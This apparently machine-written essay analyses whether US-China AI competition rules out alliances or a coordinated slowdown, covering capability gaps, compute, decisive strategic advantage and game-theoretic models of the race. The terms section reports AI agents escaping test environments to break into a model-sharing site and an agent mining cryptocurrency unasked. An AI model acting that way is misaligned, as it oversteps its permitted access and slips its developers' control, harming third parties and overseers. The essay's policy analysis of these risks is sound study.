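# Does the US-China AI Race Rule Out Alliances or a Coordinated Slowdown? The Arguments and the Manhattan Project Comparison

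## The claim and the background needed to judge it

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat that work as a contest. Many people argue that neither government will agree to slow down before one side wins, because leading in AI promises military and economic power. Their standard comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. They say no power held back from the bomb once it looked feasible. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties limiting their arsenals while remaining rivals.

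President Donald Trump made a short version of the argument in September 2026, when he rejected a call for a worldwide slowdown of AI development from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Chinese state media denounced Amodei's proposal as a ploy to delay China. Both reactions fit the argument, but two refusals in one month are weak evidence about what states can ever agree to.

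### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese challengers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data and then run it for users. Both steps take compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and analysts often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

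Export controls are government limits on selling or renting advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to another country. The US introduced its first sweeping controls on China in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the whole policy, recounts that in April 2025 the US banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

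Three more terms describe how AI might develop. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions without the developers being able to stop them.

Small versions of that last problem have already occurred. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. In China, Alibaba disclosed that a coding agent had mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. These episodes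 fall well short of the full problem, since OpenAI could still pause its training runs. They still matter to the argument because uncontrolled AI could hurt the winner of a race as badly as the loser.

### What kind of cooperation, and how implausible?

People who ask whether the two countries could "cooperate on AI" often have quite different arrangements in mind.

The most ambitious option is an alliance, in which states pool or align their AI development. Some proposed alliances exclude China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to work together on AI infrastructure because they have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Such a coalition would continue the race with more partners. The argument from the race is strongest against an alliance between Washington and Beijing, which would require each to share its most valuable technology with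 its main rival.

In a coordinated slowdown, two or more developers or states limit the pace of frontier AI on condition that the others do too. This requires less than an alliance, because they can go on distrusting each other in everything else. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through an example in which the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Models would still improve under the cap through better data and algorithms. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safely loosening the limit. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

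"Pacing" is the companies' word for a mild slowdown. Parrack defines it as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to put AI to use. A country can do this alone, but the slowdown is coordinated only if each side's restraint depends on the other's.

Another option is a minimal safety agreement, which would slow neither side down. Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, policy experts suggested a hotline for AI emergencies, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An essay on the website China-US Focus calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic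 and considers limited cooperation on particular risks more feasible.

Treating these arrangements as the same thing leads to mistakes. A sceptic may dismiss a hotline because an alliance is out of reach, and an optimist may take a hotline as a sign that a slowdown is near.

The word "implausible" needs the same care. Sometimes it means unlikely under the present leaders, and recent news offers fairly strong evidence for that. Before Xi's September visit to the United States, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told reporters for a Hindustan Times article that he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles. He added that concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis", which suggests that the obstacle is real but not permanent.

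A stronger claim is that agreement is unlikely under any leaders, because the incentives would push every government the same way. The comparison with the atomic bomb is relevant to this claim because both democracies and dictatorships built the weapon. Statements by Trump or Xi this year are only weak evidence for it.

The strongest claim is that no agreement could work even if both governments sincerely wanted one. Defending it requires identifying a barrier that political will cannot remove, such as a technical inability to detect cheating. A single workable design for an agreement would disprove it.

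### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against a coordinated slowdown has five premises.

1. A lead in frontier AI brings very large military and economic advantages.
2. So each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.
3. Neither side can check whether the other is complying with an agreement.
4. No terms suit both the leader and the follower.
5. If the United States slows down without China, it only gives away its lead.

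The strongest version of the first premise is that a lead would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all the others. The Cairo Review essay describes a belief among American officials that the first country to reach human-level general AI will gain this advantage, and calls the belief dangerous because it could tempt either side to attack the other's data centres. A weaker version holds only that the leader will grow richer and better armed. This is easier to defend, but it gives a government less reason to accept a serious risk of losing control.

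The first two premises are not enough to rule out a deal, because two states that would each race if left to themselves may both prefer a binding limit to an all-out race. Agreements are most useful in that situation. To rule out a deal, the argument also needs the claims about checking and about terms. The fifth premise rules out the remaining option, in which the leader slows down without a deal and hopes the follower does the same. Almost none of this applies to a hotline, which requires no inspection and doesn't make either side give up a lead, so someone could accept all five premises and still expect Washington and Beijing to set one up.

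Some direct evidence supports the fourth premise, about terms. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it sees itself as behind, and its officials suspect that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American edge. Beijing has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking at all. But an adviser to the Chinese government says it may no longer feel the need to link the two, now that Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models.

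The second premise assumes that both countries are running the same race, which is not certain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool they can put to use and are not aiming for "artificial general intelligence" (Chan, 2026). The article in the Hindustan Times, however, describes Chinese companies as no less focused on superintelligence than their American rivals. Perhaps both accounts are right, and Chinese officials and companies want different things.

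### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The argument is about a leader and a follower, so the size of the lead matters. It is usually measured by how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

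Several newer estimates of the gap are shorter. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed on a par with top American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In November, Dan Wang still gave the American laboratories a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

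Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. In July 2026 an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, a result Axios covered in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later British and American government testers published the same model's results on cyberattack tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. The cyberattack result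 is probably more relevant to military power. Three to nine months is a fair summary of the overall lag, but the lag can be much longer for a particular skill.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. For the best closed models, which only their owners can run, that length doubles every 5.5 months. Models with open weights, whose files anyone can download and run, trail by about 4.4 months. The leader can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long, which is a useful advantage but not a crushing one. If recursive self-improvement cut the doubling time to, for illustration, one month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. People who expect such an acceleration therefore have reason to care about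 a lead that looks trivial to others.

China is particularly strong in open-weight models. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led this group. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, roughly three months further behind than Kimi. Open weights complicate any slowdown because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

The American advantage is much larger in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per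 cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The estimates for whole countries, rather than single buildings, are closer together. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and Parrack estimates nine times. Parrack puts the ratio between a single leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5. He estimates that this would make research just 1.9 times faster at equal capability, because extra chips speed up research less than proportionally.

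One reason China is only months behind with a seventh or a ninth of the compute may be distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models in this way. China's commerce ministry defended the method as standard in the industry. To the extent that the accusation is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so slowing American development might also slow China's, which would weaken the fifth premise.

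The compute gap also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Electricity is the one input in which China has the advantage, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap. For now, China has more power than good chips to use it on. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. It considers Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls restrict the most important ways the company could expand.

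## How much military and economic power a lead in AI would bring

The strongest version of premise 1 is that a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the power to impose one's will on all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea to debates about AI well before ChatGPT. According to the Cairo Review essay, he was writing about open and closed ways of developing AI, and the idea was connected to US-China competition only later. Even the United States, which has the world's most powerful armed forces, has no such advantage over Russia or China, because either could answer an attack by destroying American cities.

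The argument that AI could bring this advantage has four steps. A developer gets ahead, then uses its models for AI research, which widens its lead. Its government then acquires weapons or cyber capabilities that nobody else can match, and even a nuclear-armed rival has to give way. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the conclusion only about a 24 per cent chance, which is still high for something so serious.

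Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential early version of this argument in June 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He draws on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, and he estimates that its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

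In a more recent and more hedged version of this argument, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that recursive self-improvement might give the leader a "runaway advantage". In September he added that Chinese projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard quotes that passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and criticises it at length.

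Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree on most of this premise but disagree about slowing down. Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks each side would be too tempted to break it and race to superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a slower pace, and one of his three steps is to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent that proves possible.

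### From an early lead to a widening gap

The evidence for automated AI research is much stronger than it was when Aschenbrenner wrote. Amodei reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half already thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

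The faster progress is, the more a lead of a given length is worth, both in weapons and in the length of tasks that models can complete. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States but seven months behind, its average lag. If AI speeds up technology tenfold, those seven months contain nearly six years of ordinary progress. That is a serious military advantage, but well short of the coalition's lead over Iraq. For a seven-month lead to match the coalition's, progress would have to be 34 to 51 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner allows for a case this extreme, in which a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

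Whether the lead also grows depends on how much of the leader's progress the follower can copy. Chinese developers have so far copied a great deal, by learning from published research and training on the outputs of American models. Chhabra of Anthropic, interviewed in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks it would be around 18 months without this copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that estimate, but if it is roughly right, copying has cut the lead by half or more.

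Theft could remove the rest of a lead. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied, and Aschenbrenner himself thought American laboratories were so poorly secured in 2024 that China could steal their key algorithms or models. With a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher, the country that was behind could begin its own rapid acceleration in AI almost at once.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concludes that leads in AI don't last. His main figure is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in 13 months. This probably overstates how much the lead shrank, because percentage gaps on a test can narrow simply because both sides are approaching the maximum score. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. American companies seem to lose each advantage within months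 and replace it with a new one.

Compute is harder to copy than a model, and the American advantage in compute will matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because compute limits how many of them a country can run. Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome that advantage by building power stations faster, because he thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. So far, China has been shorter of chips than of electricity.

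Parrack estimates that extra compute makes a leading American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's. If Chinese laboratories copied nothing, the gap should grow by nearly eleven months of Chinese progress every year. It has not grown nearly that fast, so by this rough test, copying seems to cancel most of the advantage. A widening gap is therefore plausible mainly for a leader that can keep its work secret, and American laboratories have not yet shown that they can.

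### From better models to weapons

Even if the gap widens, the leading government still has to turn its better models into power over others. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out how either country might gain or lose influence as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks that warnings about a Chinese lead skip this step. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what China would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Besides AI, a drone needs minerals, components, a factory, electricity, a trained unit to fly it, and a way to get everything to the war. Bauschard counts an advantage only if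 it works outside a benchmark, an army can use it at scale, and it survives the other side's countermeasures and next model release.

Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) made a similar complaint about benchmarks. They wanted governments to watch for systems that can automate research, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks, because robots would build factories that build more robots, and the leader would soon have billions of drones. This may eventually happen, but the first robots would have to come from existing factories, and China has the larger manufacturing base. To give the leader this advantage, a lead of months would have to last through the whole build-up.

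Bauschard's objection applies much less to cyber operations, which need no factories. A better model can start searching for flaws in other people's software as soon as its training ends. British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind in cyber capabilities, which Chhabra also uses to illustrate why six to nine months matter. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

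### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery gives a better idea of what a short lead is worth. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The companies had promptly told the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

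The work had moved quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks by an earlier model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Just over four months later, the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

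An intelligence service that alone knew of such a weakness, and could exploit it in practice, might read messages whose senders believed them safe, including encrypted traffic it had recorded years earlier. It wouldn't need to build a weapon, and the victim might never find out. So even a lead of months can be very valuable to a spy agency. But the leader can't take full advantage of the weakness for spying while also fully defending against it, because a public warning would alert every rival to the weakness.

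The advantage is also fragile. Two companies made these discoveries separately within the same few months, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese laboratory could make similar discoveries next, although the cyber results suggest that it might take longer than the overall lag implies.

Defenders were lucky in one respect, because the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had designed post-quantum cryptography to withstand future quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics, and the December findings don't affect the American standards for it. Willison (2026) had quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green in July as saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch to new algorithms was already under way. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*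 (2026), eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, back the government's call to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

That still leaves up to seven months between the announcement and the companies' deadline. A rival seven months behind could find the same weaknesses before the deadline, because its seven months run from the Americans' discovery, not their announcement. Hospitals and local governments will probably take longer to switch than two of the world's leading AI companies. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The head start may be just long enough for the fastest defenders, but it would help them much less if the system under attack had no replacement ready.

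### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

To force a rival to surrender, and not just read its messages, the leader would have to make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

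Amodei is less sure, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. He worries about cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches and about attempts to manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. He also raises the possibility that a country could fall to AI surveillance and propaganda so gradually that there would never be a clear moment for a nuclear response.

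The political scientist James Fearon disputes that a disarming strike would work in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The arithmetic supports his view. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its partners intercepted. That was a success against conventional missiles, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. The leading country would also be risking its own cities on a system it could not test against the real enemy beforehand.

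The claim that a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage is the weakest step in the argument, and nothing AI had done by December 2026 comes close to providing one. Fear of such an advantage could still do great damage, even if unfounded. Rendall and colleagues note that a state worried about a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, and that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the rival has nuclear weapons. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most of the most advanced AI chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Beijing could also threaten to sabotage American projects.

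It is easy to misjudge a rival's AI capabilities, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the fear of China winning rests on a misreading of its capabilities. The original missile gap was a nonexistent Soviet lead that alarmed American politicians in the late 1950s.

### The economic stakes

RAND has also listed five hard national security problems that AGI would bring. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they include "wonder weapons" and "systemic power shifts". Whoever invents a wonder weapon is the first to have it, but a systemic power shift can come from one country growing richer and more productive than another over many years, and that country isn't always the one that invented the technology.

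The economic gains from AI could be enormous, but a head start would give the leader little advantage unless it could also keep the other side from following. Amodei suggests that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. If two equal economies went from an ordinary 3 per cent growth rate to 15 per cent, seven months apart, the first would end up about 7 per cent larger. If it could keep the faster growth to itself for ten years, it would be three times as large.

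The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that inventing a technology first matters less than adopting it widely. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity across an economy only after many industries have adopted them, usually over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised production through its factories. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, while American businesses put computers to wider use. Ding attributes much of the difference to training, since the countries that did best had many ordinary engineers who could apply the technology, as well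 as a scientific elite.

If Ding is right, a seven-month lead at the frontier matters little economically, and Chinese policymakers are sensible to take the interest in applying AI that Kyle Chan sees among them. But Ding has found China weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so he doesn't conclude that it is winning. His history could mislead if AI can do the engineers' part of adoption, because a shortage of skilled people would then no longer slow the spread of AI as it slowed the spread of electricity. Firms would still have to buy machines and reorganise their work, so his argument is probably a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

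Unlike a weapon, economic growth can also benefit both sides. An atomic bomb is valuable to its owner because of what it can do to others, but a cancer drug that an American company develops with AI can cure Chinese patients too. Scholars of international relations say a country makes an absolute gain when it ends up better off than it was before. If governments cared only about absolute gains, each could welcome the other's progress, and the comparison with the bomb would fail.

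Governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with a rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values an arrangement at V − k(W − V), where V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much it minds the difference. Suppose also that shared progress in AI is worth 8 to the United States and 10 to China. If k is 1, Washington values the arrangement at 6 and still wants it. If k is above 4, the value is negative and Washington would prefer no arrangement.

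The size of k depends partly on whether the richer side could use its wealth to win a war. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that states have most reason to worry about relative gains when force is a practical option. Nuclear weapons make force much less practical, so the United States and China should be able to tolerate some uneven growth, but this would be far harder if either believed that AI was about to defeat its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues accept that abundance might ease conflict, but they also note that a line of thinkers since Thucydides has seen uneven growth as a cause of war.

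### How large and lasting the lead must be

Premise 1 supports the rest of the argument only if a lead in AI is so valuable that a government would refuse even limits that bound its rival equally, and would accept a real risk of losing control of AI to stay ahead.

By Aschenbrenner's own comparison, that means a lead worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, the leader would have to stay ahead for two to three years. Chhabra thinks an 18-month lead is possible without copying, in which case progress would have to be 13 to 20 times as fast. The rival must also be unable to steal or copy the work, and the leader needs time to build what its AI has designed. If new weapons take two years to produce, a seven-month lead may be over before they arrive. Even with a large enough lead, the United States would face a China with nuclear weapons,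 which Iraq did not have in 1991.

The present American lead is far from meeting these conditions, though it is large enough to matter for espionage and cyber operations. That is a good reason to compete, but not to accept a serious chance of losing control of AI. The stronger version of the premise is a forecast about how fast AI will improve itself and how well its developers can keep secrets, and a government can't rule it out. A RAND report on how AGI might change the world order describes the largest effects as "perhaps unlikely but significant". Even a one-in-ten chance that a rival could gain a decisive advantage would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, including through a limit that reliably held the rival back.

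## Whether each side does better by racing whatever the other does

According to premise 2, the United States should race whether China races or slows down, and the same goes for China. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is the better one whatever the other player does.

It is easy to believe that a government does better by racing if its rival races, since it would otherwise fall behind. It is more doubtful that it does better by racing if its rival holds back. A government that races alone may win the whole prize, but it also runs a risk of disaster that it could have avoided. Whether the premise holds therefore depends heavily on how large each government thinks that risk is.

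### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

People who defend premise 2 usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. If two AI rivals face the same choice, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

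The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the others do, and chase a rabbit if they don't. Hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are therefore both stable outcomes, meaning that no hunter would do better by switching alone. Two AI rivals in the same position might both slow down or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

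In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so if the AI race is like chicken, we would expect one country to race while the other holds back. Until one does, each has a reason to convince the other that it will never give way, and both may go too far in trying.

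Writers on AI disagree about which game the two countries are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the whole competition looks more like a stag hunt. They say a race needs a prize that only one side can have, but anyone can run a copy of DeepSeek's open models without taking it away from anyone else. Their "stag" includes both the commercial gain from developing AI together and avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

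That is a good argument that both countries could gain from cooperating, but both sides could also gain from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. To establish that the race is a stag hunt, Babic and Wong would have to show that a government would want to slow down if its rival had. The existence of software that everyone can share doesn't show this, because a military lead is valuable precisely when others lack it. The chance of a catastrophe that would hit both countries is a better reason to expect a stag hunt, but they don't use it.

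### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country gets 10 if it races alone and wins, 6 if both slow down, 3 from an even race, and 0 if it slows down while the other wins. A catastrophe subtracts 30 from each country's payoff, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both slow down, q if one races, and p if both race.

Take a country whose rival has slowed down. If it slows down too, it gets 6. If it races, it gets 10 with probability 1 − q and −30 with probability q, so racing is worth

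10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

Racing is the better choice only if 10 − 40q is more than 6, which means q must be below (10 − 6)/(10 + 30), or 10 per cent.

If the rival races, slowing down is worth −30q, because the country wins nothing and still suffers if the rival causes a catastrophe. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) − 30p, or 3 − 33p. Slowing down is better only if p exceeds (3 + 30q)/33, which is about 14 per cent when q is 5 per cent and about 23 per cent when q is 15 per cent.

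Four pairs of probabilities give four different situations. Slowing down together is worth 6 in all of them.

| q | p | Racing alone | Slowing while the rival races | Both racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 8 | −1.5 | 0.36 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 8 | −1.5 | −3.6 | Chicken |
| 15% | 20% | 4 | −4.5 | −3.6 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | 4 | −4.5 | −6.9 | Restraint is always better |

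Premise 2 is true only in the prisoner's dilemma. The prizes and the hostility between the two countries are the same in every row, and only the danger changes. Nobody can measure that danger in advance, so governments have to act on what they believe about it.

Experts disagree about whether the risk reaches the illustrative 10 per cent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in a large survey saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. This differs slightly from q, because the researchers were judging AI in general rather than a race by one country. But it suggests that a reasonable government could put q above or below 10 per cent.

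The threshold also depends on how much winning alone is worth. If it were worth 7, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice only when q was below about 3 per cent. If it were worth 20, the threshold would be 28 per cent. Aschenbrenner raises a related objection, arguing that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise how much military and economic power is at stake. A government that hears of rapid progress might therefore raise its estimate of the danger and still want to race.

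A philosophy teacher's post on the website LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler formula. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who thinks the chance would have to be "well north of 50%". Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and still be able to retaliate. A country that held back from building AI would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built it and kept control of it.

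*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly answers that the tipping point doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. But Ash's worry still matters, because it affects how sure a country must be that its rival will slow down. In the third row's stag hunt, a country should slow down if it sees at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will too. If losing were worth −10 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, that threshold would rise to 82 per cent. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the country would need much more evidence about its rival, so verification would matter far more.

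### When the two governments disagree about the risk

The example assumes that both governments believe the same probabilities, which is unlikely. If Washington believes the numbers in the first row and Beijing believes those in the third, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both slow down, but it would rather race than be left behind, so it races too. If Beijing believed the numbers in the fourth row instead, it would hold back and Washington would race alone. In both cases, one government with little fear of a catastrophe is enough to prevent a joint slowdown.

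A government may also think that it would be more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent if it races alone, 15 per cent if only the other races, and 20 per cent if both do. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 8 and holding back is worth 6. If the rival races, racing is worth −3.6 and holding back is worth −4.5. So both race, although each expects this to turn out nearly ten points worse than a joint slowdown. This may be the most realistic version of premise 2. It requires only that each government trust its own engineers more than the other's, even if both are worried about AI.

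Some combinations have no stable outcome. If Washington is in a stag hunt and Beijing is in chicken, Washington wants to do what Beijing does, while Beijing wants to do the opposite of what Washington does. Each would keep changing course in response to the other, at least while it could see what the other was doing.

Governments can't easily clear up such differences by talking. In a game of chicken, a country gains by sounding unafraid, because that may persuade its rival to back down. In a stag hunt, it gains by sounding worried, because that reassures its rival, but a country that secretly plans to race would also want to reassure its rival. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy, and a rival might attempt one.

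### How a race wears down precautions

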